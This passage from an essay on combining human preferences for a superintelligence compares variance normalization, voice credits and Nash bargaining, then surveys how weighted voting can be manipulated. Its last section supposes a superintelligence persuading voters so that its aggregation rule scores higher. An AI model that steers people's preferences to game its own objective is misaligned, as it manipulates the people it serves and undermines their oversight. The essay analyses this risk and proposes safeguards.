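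Their example against giving theories equal ranges is about Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to a theory under which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly everything else is either fine or equally wrong. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the second as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, and Sophie should let the murderer in, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

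Something similar could happen with people. If everyone's preferences were scaled to the same range, one absolutist among a hundred million people could block a lie that everyone else wanted told to save a family. For the others, saving one family covers only a tiny fraction of the distance between the best and worst worlds they can imagine, while the lie takes up the absolutist's whole scale. A superintelligence would make this worse by putting far more extreme outcomes within reach. Variance normalization reduces the problem because it accounts for how utilities are distributed between the extremes.

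MacAskill and colleagues then offer two mathematical arguments. For the first, think of Ann's four utilities as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has four equal coordinates and no influence on the result. The more Ann's point differs from such a point, the more say she has. The nearest one has her average, 0.2625, in all four places, and its distance from her is

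√( (u(x₁) − m)² + … + (u(xₙ) − m)² ),

which is her standard deviation multiplied by √n. For Ann this is about 0.85, and for Ben it is 1. If equal say means equal distance from indifference, everyone must have the same standard deviation.

This result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equal ranges. If distance is the sum of the differences, the argument supports a third scale, based on how far options lie from a person's median. MacAskill and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that it isn't obviously correct. So this argument counts more against the suggestions of Sen and Sepielli than against equal ranges.

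The second argument draws on the study of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what other people want and give one person a tiny amount of extra weight. Her expected benefit rises a little, because she will sometimes change the result. Variance normalization is the only scale that makes this rise the same for everyone, as measured on that scale. If we counted only how often she changed the result, and not how much she gained each time, the argument would support equalizing the average difference between two options. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to count the gains, which seems right if intensity is supposed to matter. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best of these scales.

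### What the case for variance takes for granted

The standard deviation depends on how much weight each option has. Suppose X is "plant trees", and it is split into "plant oaks" and "plant limes", which Ann and Ben consider equally good. Five options now have equal weight instead of four. Ann's standard deviation rises to 0.482, Ben's falls slightly to 0.490, and Y beats either kind of tree by 2.14 to 2.07. The split changes the winner to Y even though nobody's preferences have changed. Scaling preferences to equal ranges would select Y in both cases.

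Weighting the options by how likely they are to arise would solve this, because oaks and limes would share the weight that trees had before. MacAskill and colleagues propose using probabilities that don't change as people learn more. People disagree about probabilities, but the authors reply that combining preferences requires a shared set anyway. If a superintelligence supplied the probabilities, its opinion of what was likely would help determine how much say each person had.

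The AI researcher Abram Demski has described variance normalization as strategy-proof, provided that everyone agrees about how likely each outcome is. He reports that Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, told him that people are far from agreeing about likely election outcomes in practice, and that the strategic voting that quadratic voting encourages is particularly bad among methods of this kind. Quinn also said that a voting method should be judged by how good its results are for the voters, and that resisting strategy is only a means to that. After hearing this, Demski thought equal ranges would probably work better in practice, although they reward exaggeration, but he acknowledged that he hadn't fully understood Quinn's reasons. This second-hand opinion doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that the assumption of shared probabilities is the weak point in the case for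 variance normalization.

### Equal voice credits are also a normalization

Equal budgets of voice credits implicitly put everyone on a common scale, and it is possible to say exactly which one.

Suppose Dina has C credits for several separate issues, with intensities u₁, u₂ and so on, and one more vote is equally likely to be pivotal on each. As before, her best plan is to cast votes in proportion to her intensities, with squares that add up to C. The number of votes she casts on issue j is therefore

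vⱼ = √C × uⱼ / √(u₁² + u₂² + …).

The square root in the denominator is the Euclidean (straight-line) length of her list of intensities. Giving everyone equal credits has the effect of dividing each person's intensities by the length of their own list, then multiplying everyone's results by the same number. With 100 credits each, four people would vote as follows.

| | Intensity on the first issue | Intensity on the second | Votes on the first | Votes on the second |
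|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 10 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Eli | 1 | 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Fay | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gus | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Dina cares ten times as much as Eli about both issues, but they cast the same votes. If Dina and Gus disagree about the first issue, Gus wins by 10 votes to 7.07, even though Dina cares ten times as much about it as Gus does.

People who care little overall or have only one or two concerns gain from this scale. People who care strongly about many issues lose, including anyone who depends on many public services, like Sam, who relied on public housing, a clinic and a bus route. Dina may not have chosen to have many urgent problems, which weakens the defense that she has as much influence as anyone else and has chosen to spread it.

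The scale is also a form of variance normalization. Suppose Dina gains 10 from each issue she wins and loses 10 from each she loses. Two issues have four possible packages of results, worth 20, 0, 0 and −20 to her. The standard deviation of these values is √200, or about 14.1, which is also the length of her list of intensities, (10, 10). The standard deviation equals the length for any number of separate issues, as long as all packages have equal weight.

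Equal ranges correspond to a different ballot, on which each person honestly divides 100 points in proportion to her intensities. Dina would give each issue 50 points and Fay would give the first issue all 100, so Fay would have twice Dina's weight on that issue. With voice credits she has only 1.4 times as much. Variance favours Dina, who has two concerns, for the same reason that it favoured Ann, who has a single wish. It gives more weight to people whose best and worst outcomes are rare. Caring about more issues makes those outcomes rarer, so Dina gets everything she wants in only one package out of four, while Fay does in two.

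### Equality of power

With voice credits, influence has the same price on every issue, whether or not anyone else cares about that issue. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making* (Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl) proposes that people pay according to the loss they impose on others. Two people have equal power if each may impose the same total loss on everyone else by moving the result towards what she wants. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that the resources devoted to one person's life should be measured by how important those resources are to others.

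Calculating that cost requires a common scale. Immorlica and colleagues choose the scale on which a little extra power would be worth the same to everyone. They say they are defining this scale rather than measuring it, because their model has no "true" utilities to compare. If all of a person's intensities double, her scaling factor halves and nothing else changes.

In their model each issue is a quantity, such as the size of a park, and a person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the result and their ideal. When there is only one issue, equality of power produces the median of people's ideals. Suppose five equally large groups want parks of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20 hectares. Giving everyone the same scaling factor would produce the average, 6.8 hectares, if all the groups cared equally, and about 15 hectares if the group that wanted 20 cared ten times as much as the others. Under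 equality of power the park is 3 hectares in both cases. Everyone pulls on the result with the same force, however strongly they feel and however far away their ideal is, so the result settles where equal numbers pull each way. For a single issue, equality of power therefore ignores intensity, as majority rule does.

With several issues, people can again trade influence on one for influence on another, but changing an issue uses up more influence when others care more about it. Suppose the population as a whole puts four times as much weight on the size of a hospital as on the size of a park. A person who changes the hospital's size by a and the park's by b must then keep 4a² + b² within 100, the limit on the burden she may impose. If she cares equally about changing each, she changes the hospital's size by 2.2 and the park's by 8.9. If both issues counted equally toward the limit, as with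 voice credits, she would change each by 7.1.

Under equality of power, prices also adjust to the unit of measurement. If the price were always the square of the change, measuring the park in acres instead of hectares would alter how much influence people could buy over it.

Although the cost and the scale in this definition depend on each other, Immorlica and colleagues prove that an outcome and a scale that fit together exist, at least approximately, when the population is large enough and losses have the form described above. They leave it to later work to find a procedure that would reach this outcome when people act strategically.

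### The Nash bargaining solution

It is possible to combine preferences without choosing units at all. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what two people should agree on if both know what will happen should they fail to agree. Call person i's utility in that event dᵢ, her baseline. The Nash bargaining solution considers only options that leave nobody below her baseline, and selects the one with the largest product of gains:

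(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same option wins. Nash showed that picking the option with the highest product is the only rule under which the units don't matter, nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, removing an option that wasn't selected doesn't change the result, and people in symmetrical positions get the same.

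If Ann and Ben end up with W when they fail to agree, both baselines are 0. The products are 0 for X, 0.05 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y wins. Nash also allowed lotteries, and these do better. With probability q of X and 1 − q of Y, the product is

(0.05 + 0.95q) × (1 − q),

which is largest at q = 0.47. Ann and Ben would therefore come close to tossing a coin between X and Y, and their expected gains would be 0.50 and 0.53.

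In the running example, suppose that failing to agree would be as bad for everyone as losing. If A has probability q, the product is q⁶⁰ × (3(1 − q))⁴⁰. The 3s multiply the product by the same amount whatever q is, so they don't affect which q makes it largest. The product is largest at q = 0.6, which gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. The forty therefore get a chance in proportion to their numbers, and caring more does not increase it.

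The rule still contains exchange rates between people's gains. Nash's solution also maximizes the weighted sum of gains when each person's weight is one divided by her gain at that solution. For Ann and Ben, these weights are 2 and 1.9. X then scores 2 × 1 = 2 and Y scores 2 × 0.05 + 1.9 × 1 = 2, which is why the rule mixes them.

Bargaining replaces the hard question of which unit to use with the question of which baseline to use, meaning the outcome if people fail to agree. If the baseline were Z, Ben would already have everything he wanted, and the only possible improvement would be Y. If it were X, Ann would accept nothing else. A superintelligence following this rule would need to know the baseline, and there is no obvious answer for a decision that all of humanity has to live with.

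### When some people want others harmed

All these scales treat a wish to hurt someone like any other wish. Suppose Carl hates Ben and wants the opposite of what Ben wants, so his utilities for X, Y, Z and W are 1, 0, 0 and 1. They have the same range and standard deviation as Ben's. Adding Carl's utilities to Ben's gives 1 for every option, so Carl cancels Ben's effect on the result. If there were a second person like Carl, the total for the three of them would be highest for the options Ben likes least.

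Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows how this could get much worse. In the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as though a randomly chosen vote would decide the result. In his example, a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the greatest possible punishment. The fanatics would accept a high probability of a lesser punishment in place of a low probability of the maximum. The heretics' delegates must treat that low probability as real. If the maximum is terrible enough, they do best by agreeing to the lesser punishment, so nearly every delegate votes for it.

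The lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as it is much less bad than the worst thing a superintelligence could devise. Cederborg observes that the negotiating rules would then treat the heretics as almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and what they want.

He is criticizing a bargaining rule, but a normalized sum can go wrong in the same way. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one fanatic, and the maximum punishment is a thousand times as bad for the 99 as the lesser punishment.

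| | Nobody harmed | Lesser punishment | Maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 99 | 1 | 0.999 | 0 |
| The fanatic | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 99 | 99.4 | 1 |

The lesser punishment wins. The maximum punishment has no chance of winning, but including it shrinks the difference between the other two options to almost nothing on the 99's scales. Without it, the 99 would each score being left alone at 1 and the lesser punishment at 0, and the fanatic would lose by 99 to 1.

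Variance normalization gives the same wrong result if the three options have equal weight. It gives a better one if the maximum punishment has a weight of one in a million and the other two options share the rest. The 99 would then lose about 89 units in total from the lesser punishment, and the fanatic would gain 2. Whether variance normalization protects people from extreme threats therefore depends on the probabilities somebody assigned to those threats.

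In the 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism of the parliamentary version, using the example of the 1% who want a hell for everyone else. More generally, if a fraction f of people want a hell that is h times as bad as a good future is good, an ordinary person's expected value at the random-dictator baseline is (1 − f) − fh, which is negative when f is above 1/(1 + h). If h were a million, one such person in a million would be enough to make it negative.

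Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal.

### Keeping hostile wishes out of the result

Cederborg's own remedy is to count a preference about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics with the maximum punishment, so the heretics would have no reason to accept the lesser one. In the table above, the fanatic's numbers would disappear and the first option would win by 99 to 98.9.

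The rule would stop people who openly want others to suffer. It might not stop an inquisitor who believes torture saves souls, since he could say he was concerned for Steve's well-being. It could also exclude too many preferences. If Steve is a murderer, most people want him in prison to keep others safe, and he may not approve of counting that preference. Someone would have to decide whether it is about Steve or about public safety.

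The order in which the superintelligence normalizes preferences and removes hostile ones matters too. Suppose nine tenths of a fanatic's scale is taken up by wanting heretics punished, and the rest is about parks and buses. If the superintelligence normalizes first, she keeps a tenth of an ordinary person's say about parks and buses, which in effect penalizes her for her hatred. If it removes the hostile part first, she has a full say about them, and so an equal voice on all her legitimate concerns.

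Another remedy is to change the baseline, but it works only for bargaining. If everyone is left unharmed when they fail to agree, any punishment would put the heretics below their baseline, so Nash's rule would exclude it. Changing the baseline doesn't affect which option has the highest sum of utilities, because adding a constant to someone's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount.

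A baseline that protects everyone also gives everyone a veto. If B in the running example meant leaving things as they are, the forty could block A, but so could a single person, even if she hardly cared. A baseline taken from the present would also protect present injustices, for example by letting a slave owner start negotiations already owning slaves. Cederborg warns that simply dropping the assumption of a random vote would let any solid majority, however narrow, do anything it liked to everyone else.

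The remaining possibility is to protect individuals before adding up preferences. The superintelligence would remove every option that would seriously harm someone against her will, and combine preferences only over the rest. It would also have to leave out the removed options when setting each person's scale. Otherwise, people who dread torture would have a longer scale than people who don't mind it, and so less say about parks and buses.

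Cederborg thinks some protection of this kind is essential. He argues that in any system that does what a group wants, billions of other people determine which preferences about Steve the system adopts, and Steve has no meaningful influence over them. He considers this a decisive reason for almost anyone to oppose building such a system, whether it uses majority rule or something more complicated. That seems too strong as a claim about every possible rule, because the danger to Steve depends on how many people want to harm him and how the rule treats their wishes. A lone fanatic, for example, loses by 99 to 1 once the scale excludes the maximum punishment. But if most people wanted Steve harmed, no choice of units would help him, since they would have the larger total even on a fair scale.

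Protecting individuals first would help Steve, but somebody has to write the list of protections. Yudkowsky refused to do this in 2004 because he thought a bill of rights written by the programmers would amount to a takeover. People could vote on the list instead, but a majority hostile to Steve could then exclude him from its protections.

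## How weighted say could be manipulated

When there are two options and everyone has one vote, people can't do better than to vote for the option they prefer. If a rule gives more weight to those who care more or have more at stake, people can gain by appearing to care more or have more at stake. Groups can gain by coordinating, and whoever writes the questions or measures the weights can change the result without casting a vote.

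### Exaggeration

Suppose Cat and Dan each score three options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best. The option with the highest total wins.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's honest ratings | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dan's honest ratings | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Sum if Cat rates Y at 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Y wins if both are honest, but Cat can make X win by rating Y at 0. Equal ranges don't stop her, because her ratings still run from 0 to 1. Dan can reply by rating X at 0. X and Y then tie at 1, and the ballots show only which option each person likes best.

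In a large electorate, each extra tenth of a point for an option is about as likely to change the result as the one before. A strategic voter therefore pushes every rating to 0 or 1. Demski notes that the rule then becomes approval voting, in which people mark the options they find acceptable. That is a respectable voting method, but it records very little about how strongly people feel.

Variance normalization penalizes exaggeration because it divides ratings by their standard deviation, which usually rises when someone pushes ratings to the extremes. If Cat rates Y at 0, her score for X falls from 2.43 to 2.12. For someone with no idea which options are in contention, this penalty is just large enough to make honest rating the best strategy. But Cat knows that the contest is between X and Y, so she still gains by lying. If she is honest, Y beats X by 3.91 to 3.66, but if she lies, X wins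 by 3.35 to 2.45.

Quadratic voting has a similar weakness when there are more than two options. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that a person can sometimes gain by casting more votes for another option than for her favourite. She might do this if her favourite had no chance of winning and her second choice was in a close race.

All these lies depend on knowing roughly how other people will vote, so keeping polls and running totals secret is a good defence. This defence would weaken if everyone had an AI assistant that could predict the result.

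### What strategy-proof rules allow

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. For a single decision between options A and B, with no payments, a strategy-proof rule cannot use reported intensity. If reporting an intensity of 10 instead of 1 made A more likely to win, an A supporter whose true intensity is 1 would gain by reporting 10.

Even rules that use only people's rankings can be manipulated when there are three or more options. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks a single winner from whatever rankings people give, if at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one person always gets her favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by lying about her ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often such chances arise, or how easily people could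 spot them.

One way around the theorem is a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what she wants. No one has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. Gibbard showed in 1977 that when people's preferences are unrestricted, every strategy-proof rule that always respects unanimous wishes is a random dictatorship.

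Wojtowicz and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that more strategy-proof rules are possible if preferences have a simpler structure. They assume that an AI system will face many separate questions and that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the features of the possible answers. Under those assumptions, voting question by question is also strategy-proof. People report only which side they prefer on each question, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

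Ignoring the strength of preferences can lead to worse choices. In the running example, sixty people prefer A with intensity 1 and forty prefer B with intensity 3, so a random dictatorship selects A 60% of the time. The expected total of satisfied intensity is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 120 = 84, while tossing a coin would give 90 and choosing B would give 120. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do compared with the best choice, and that in the worst cases, as here, a minority with strong preferences opposes a majority with mild ones. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and answers from language models, but this pattern was generally absent there, and weighted voting exists mainly for cases where it is present.

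Another way around the theorem is to charge people for changing the result. In the Clarke-Groves system, named after two economists, everyone reports how much money the decision is worth to them, and the option with the larger total wins. Anyone whose report changed the result pays the amount by which everyone else preferred the other option. Suppose Ana values A at $30 more than B, and everyone else together values B at $25 more than A. A wins and Ana pays $25. If she valued A at only $20 more than B, claiming $30 would still make A win, but she would pay $25 for a gain of $20, so she would do better to be honest.

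These payments deter a lone liar but not two people working together. Suppose A is worth only 3 each to Ana and her friend Bea, and everyone else together still prefers B by 25. If both claim 100, A wins by 200 to 25. A would still win by 100 to 25 if either claim were removed, so neither is pivotal and neither woman pays anything. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, considers this perhaps the system's worst defect. He adds that the authorities would have to destroy the money they collect, since returning it would distort people's incentives, and that the amount destroyed can exceed the benefit of a better decision. The payments also favour the rich in the same way as quadratic voting with money.

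Strategy-proofness protects against one person lying about a preference when the voters, questions and weights are already settled. The other kinds of manipulation don't require lying about preferences.

### Collusion

Under quadratic voting, one person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes on an issue, but ten people who cast one vote each need only 10 credits in total. Someone who wants ten votes therefore has good reason to recruit nine others to cast one vote each.

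A group also has a reason to buy more votes in total. A voter deciding alone counts only her own benefit from each vote. If M people with the same intensity u agree to act together, they count the benefit to all of them, so each should buy pMu votes instead of pu. The group then casts M times as many votes as its members would have cast separately.

In the running example, the total intensity for B is twice that for A, so with p = 0.1, B should win by 12 votes to 6. If nine of the sixty A supporters collude, each buys 0.9 votes instead of 0.1. The nine then cast 8.1 votes and the other fifty-one cast 5.1, so A wins by 13.2 to 12.

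Each of the nine has a reason to cheat the others, because a member who secretly bought only 0.1 votes would save 0.80 in payments and lose 0.16 in expected benefit. Weyl argues that this temptation would often break up a group when the two sides are evenly balanced, but is less likely to when one side is well ahead. If one member has already bought half the votes needed to overturn the lead, it becomes much cheaper for another to buy the rest, so keeping the agreement can be in each member's own interest.

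He estimated how many people would have to collude to do serious damage in a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. He assumed that the colluders were the most extreme people on one side and that a few people cared enormously.

| Assumptions about the group | Colluders needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody else expects it, and its members keep their promises | 3 to 7 |
| Nobody else expects it, and each member must gain by doing her share | Nearly 100 |
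| Everybody else expects it and buys more votes in response | About 1,000 |

The last figure is much larger because people who expect collusion expect a closer result, which makes their own votes worth more to them. Weyl estimated the waste at about 0.5% with 100 colluders whom everyone expected, compared with 0.058% without collusion. He used approximations instead of full proofs, and said he was at least 90% confident in results of this kind.

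Weyl, who invented quadratic voting, concludes that collusion is unlikely to be a severe threat in large populations, because the authorities would probably notice a group of the necessary size. This seems too optimistic. A group of a thousand people need not be secret, since many churches, unions and political parties are far larger and can openly advise their members how to vote. Collusion also requires a group that large only if ordinary voters notice the group and work out how much closer it makes the result. When nobody else expects collusion, according to Weyl, quadratic voting does hardly better than Clarke and Groves's payments, which two people can defeat.

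Majority rule limits what a few extremists can achieve, because each has only one vote. However, Weyl points out that majority rule also gives members of a group less reason to break with it, and gives people outside the group no way to respond by casting more votes.

With voice credits, the nine A supporters could not spend beyond their budgets, but people could still trade votes across issues. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and care about different projects. If each spends all her credits on her own project, each project gets 10 votes. If each splits her credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes this as multiplying voting power by √2. Ten people with ten separate projects could each get about 31.6 votes for their own by splitting their credits evenly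 among all ten.

People with less extreme preferences can also make trades. In an example by Georgescu and colleagues, two people vote on three options, using negative numbers for votes against.

| | Before the trade | Cost | After the trade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6, 5, −4 | 77 | 7, 4, −3 | 74 |
| Second person | 10, 1, −1 | 102 | 9, 2, −2 | 89 |

The total for each option stays the same, but both people have credits left over for more votes. People on opposite sides can save even more. If one person plans to cast seven votes for an option and another plans to cast nine against it, they can agree that only the second will vote, casting two against. That uses 4 credits instead of 130. If everyone traded equally well, much of the advantage would cancel out, so trading mainly helps people who are better organized than their opponents.

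Under quadratic voting, someone could also get ten votes by bribing ten people to use one credit each, instead of bribing one person to use 100. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) argues that quadratic voting can therefore make bribery cheaper, unless people with little voting power begin to value their votes more because those votes are more likely to matter.

The best defence against collusion and vote-buying is a secret ballot that gives voters no way to prove how they voted. People who agree to collude can then break the agreement without the others knowing, and a briber can't tell whether the people he bribed voted as he wanted. This would do less to prevent collusion within families or congregations whose members trust one another.

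### False identities

One person with several identities can gain what colluders gain without trusting anyone else. Under quadratic voting, a budget of 100 credits buys 10 votes on one issue. Split evenly over ten identities, the same budget buys 10 × √10, or about 31.6 votes. In general, splitting a budget evenly over n identities multiplies the votes by √n.

If quadratic voting gives every registered identity its own 100 credits, a person with ten identities can cast 100 votes instead of 10. Majority rule allows the same tenfold gain, since that person could cast ten votes instead of one. Gaining votes by splitting a fixed sum across identities is specific to quadratic voting, and it matters most when people pay with money.

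A fee for each identity reduces the gain but does not remove it. Suppose each identity costs c to set up and then spends w on votes. A person with a budget of a can afford a/(w + c) identities, which together cast

a√w / (w + c)

votes. This is largest when w = c, and it then equals a/(2√c). With 100 credits and a fee of 1, she would create fifty identities and cast 50 votes. Doubling the fee reduces this to about 35. But with twice the budget she would have twice the votes, so the quadratic price no longer does anything to restrain big spenders.

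*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for online organizations whose members vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. No voting rule based only on how many tokens each account holds can stop a rich person's voting power from growing at least in proportion to her wealth.

They also calculated what an attack would have cost on fifty past proposals in five such organizations. In the largest, Uniswap, matching all the votes actually cast would have cost about $303 million on average under one vote per token. Under quadratic voting, an attacker with many accounts could have matched them for about $75,000. The same money in a single account would have bought less than 0.4% of the votes needed. These attacks are hypothetical, and honest members might have voted in greater numbers if they had seen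 one coming.

Weyl's estimates for California are more reassuring because he considered a single fraudster in an otherwise genuine population. To do much damage, she would have to pose as one or two dozen people if nobody expected the fraud, or as hundreds of thousands if people partly expected it. These estimates may be a reasonable guide for a country with a good electoral register, but they don't apply where an account costs a few cents.

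The obvious defence is to check that each voter is a different real person. Bennett and colleagues note that existing online checks can invade people's privacy, exclude those who can't or won't enrol, and fail when people sell their credentials. They also suggest requiring a proposal to pass a second vote under a different rule, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. A superintelligence could presumably recognize invented people easily. A real person who rents out her identity is harder to deal with, because she is in effect taking a bribe.

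### Agenda control

When everyone has equal voice credits, whoever writes the questions can weaken a group by threatening it on many issues at once. In the earlier example with ten decisions, the forty cared three times as much about the tenth as about the others, and won it by 283 votes to 190. If the agenda-setter adds five more proposals that threaten the forty just as badly and that the sixty mildly support, the forty have to spread their credits over six urgent issues, and they lose each one by 155 votes to 151. Summed intensities would still favour the forty by 120 to 60 on each.

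Giving everyone more credits to match the longer agenda would not help, because it would multiply both sides' votes by the same number. The forty would do better to give up some of the six issues and save the rest, if they could agree on which to give up.

Bundling works in the opposite way. If the agenda-setter combines all ten original decisions into one package, everyone spends their whole budget on it. The sixty win by 600 votes to 400, the same ratio as in an ordinary vote. The forty therefore lose the tenth decision along with the rest.

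An agenda-setter can defeat storable votes by splitting an issue. When each person has a single bonus vote, the forty can win the tenth decision by 80 votes to 66. But if the agenda-setter divides that decision into four proposals that can pass separately, the forty can win only one of them, by using all their bonus votes on it. If they spread those votes over all four, they lose every one.

Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the result. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the copy does not change the winner under quadratic voting if people's votes for the other options stay the same, but this condition is hard to meet when people have a fixed budget. Suppose thirty people each cast 10 votes for a park and twenty-five each cast 10 for a car park, so the park wins by 300 to 250. If the ballot offers two nearly identical parks, the thirty may split their credits evenly between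 them and cast 7.07 votes for each. Each park then gets 212 votes, and the car park wins.

Publishing the full agenda before anyone spends credits helps, because people can then plan for it and object to decoys or misleading bundles. Letting each group add questions would also help, since the forty could then threaten the sixty in return, but this could lengthen the ballot without improving it. Drawing the questions at random from a pool that anyone can add to would be a strong defence, though someone would still have to decide when two proposals are really the same.

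### Inflated stakes

If votes are weighted by stakes, exaggerating on the ballot achieves nothing, because the ballot records only which side a person is on. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, weighted majority rule is no easier to manipulate than ordinary majority rule, and sincere voting is everyone's best strategy. People who want more influence will therefore try to change the weights.

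In the running example, A would win by 126 to 120 if the sixty persuaded the assessors that they each had 2.1 at stake instead of 1. They might hire experts, describe minor inconveniences as hardships, or lobby for a definition of stakes that favours them.

In a small group, a slight exaggeration can have a large effect. Someone with a weight of 1 can never change the result against three people with a weight of 2 each, because any two of them outweigh the other two voters. If she exaggerates her stake enough to raise her weight to 2, she has as much power as anyone else.

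People can also acquire real stakes to gain more say. Someone who opposes a reservoir could buy a house in the valley, and a company could build a factory there and point to the jobs that would disappear. Even a perfectly accurate assessor would count these stakes, because they are real. Basing the weights on people's circumstances before the proposal became public would remove much of the incentive, but it would miss people who moved there afterward for unrelated reasons.

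Wojtowicz and colleagues give a more general reason for settling the weights early. A random dictatorship can give some people a higher chance of being drawn and remain strategy-proof, but only if those chances don't depend on what people report. This suggests that assessors should rely on evidence people can't easily influence, such as the height of a house above the river, instead of asking them how much they would suffer. But the people who set the weights then have a lot of power, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who they should be.

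### Changed preferences

A superintelligence that could read minds would catch Cat if she falsely claimed that Y was worth nothing to her. But Demski points out that she would then have a reason to make the claim true. If she taught herself to despise Y, her real ratings would be 1, 0 and 0, and X would win by 1.5 to 1. He suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking might be real-life examples of this.

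Cat takes a risk by doing so. If Y wins anyway, she has to live with a result she now hates but would once have been fairly content with. People who raise others to be more extreme leave most of that risk to those they raise. For example, a sect, a party or a government could bring up children to care intensely about its cause.

A small change could be enough. Suppose the forty had intensity 1.4 and would lose 60 to 56. If their leaders raised this to 1.6, they would win 64 to 60. The sixty could respond in the same way. If both sides doubled their original intensities, A would still win, by 120 to 112, but the losers would mind twice as much.

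A scale that covers everything a person cares about provides some protection against manipulation. Suppose Alice's scale runs from 0, for the worst life she can imagine, to 1, for getting everything she wants. She becomes so fixated on having a park that even the best life without one scores only 0.1. She will probably get her park, because going without it would lower her score by 0.9. But if a park turns out to be impossible, everything else she cares about has to fit into the bottom tenth of her scale. Losing her home might then lower her score by only 0.05, and a neighbour who would gain 0.1 from taking it would outweigh her. Being extreme about one thing reduces her influence over everything else. This protection disappears when there is only a single irreversible decision, because there is nothing else for her to lose influence over.

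Extrapolating people's preferences, as Yudkowsky proposed, might undo some deliberate changes to them. If Cat learned to despise Y only to win a vote, she would probably drop the attitude once she reflected on where it came from. Extrapolation is less likely to undo the effects of growing up in a sect. It involves working out what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and someone raised in a sect may wish she were more devout, so extrapolation could strengthen the preference that her upbringing gave her. A superintelligence could exclude preferences that came from indoctrination, but it would need a way to distinguish indoctrination from an ordinary religious or political upbringing.

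A cut-off date is simpler. The superintelligence would use people's preferences as they stood on a date before anyone expected them to affect its decisions, so people would gain nothing by becoming more extreme afterwards. The date would have to be in the past when it was announced, so the superintelligence would have to reconstruct old preferences from records and memories. A cut-off would also ignore good reasons for changing one's mind. A man who favoured a factory before learning that it would poison his well would still count as a supporter, and people born after the date would have no preferences to count.

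The superintelligence could freeze people's weights but still let them change sides. A man who had thought a factory would bring him a bus route could then vote against it, but only with the small weight he had when he believed that. The superintelligence could fix this by letting someone's weight rise when she learns a relevant fact but not when a campaign makes her angry. This is probably the best version of the idea, but campaigns often make people angry by telling them facts, and the superintelligence would have to decide how much of the rise in weight to allow.

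### Manipulation by the weigher

A superintelligence that measures how much people care would probably also talk to them, and could change how much they care. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which today's AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts lost even when they could choose their issues, do research and practise beforehand, and compete for bonuses of £1,000. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

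Donating money is a closer measure of intensity than giving an opinion, but these results concern text conversations and do not show how long the effects last. A little persuasion could decide a weighted vote. If conversations with a superintelligence reduced the forty's intensity from 3 to 1.4, A would win by 60 to 56. None of the forty would have changed sides, so the result of an ordinary vote would be the same before and after the conversations.

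Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept influence when someone persuades voters with public reasons that the voters endorse after reflection, but not when it comes from charisma, manipulative skill, threats or bribes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from producing more information quickly, and that coached experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. This makes the distinction harder to apply, because a system could give people true information, which resembles giving them reasons, and still steer everyone towards one result by choosing which facts each person heard.

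This could happen even if the superintelligence followed its rule. Suppose the rule was to maximize the total intensity of satisfied preferences. Choosing B would give a total of 120. If the superintelligence first persuaded the sixty to prefer B with intensity 1, the total would be 180, so it would follow the rule better by persuading them. A safer rule would count only preferences that the superintelligence had not influenced. But it would influence almost everyone in some way, so the practical defence is to have one system measure preferences and forbid it to advise voters or benefit from any particular result.

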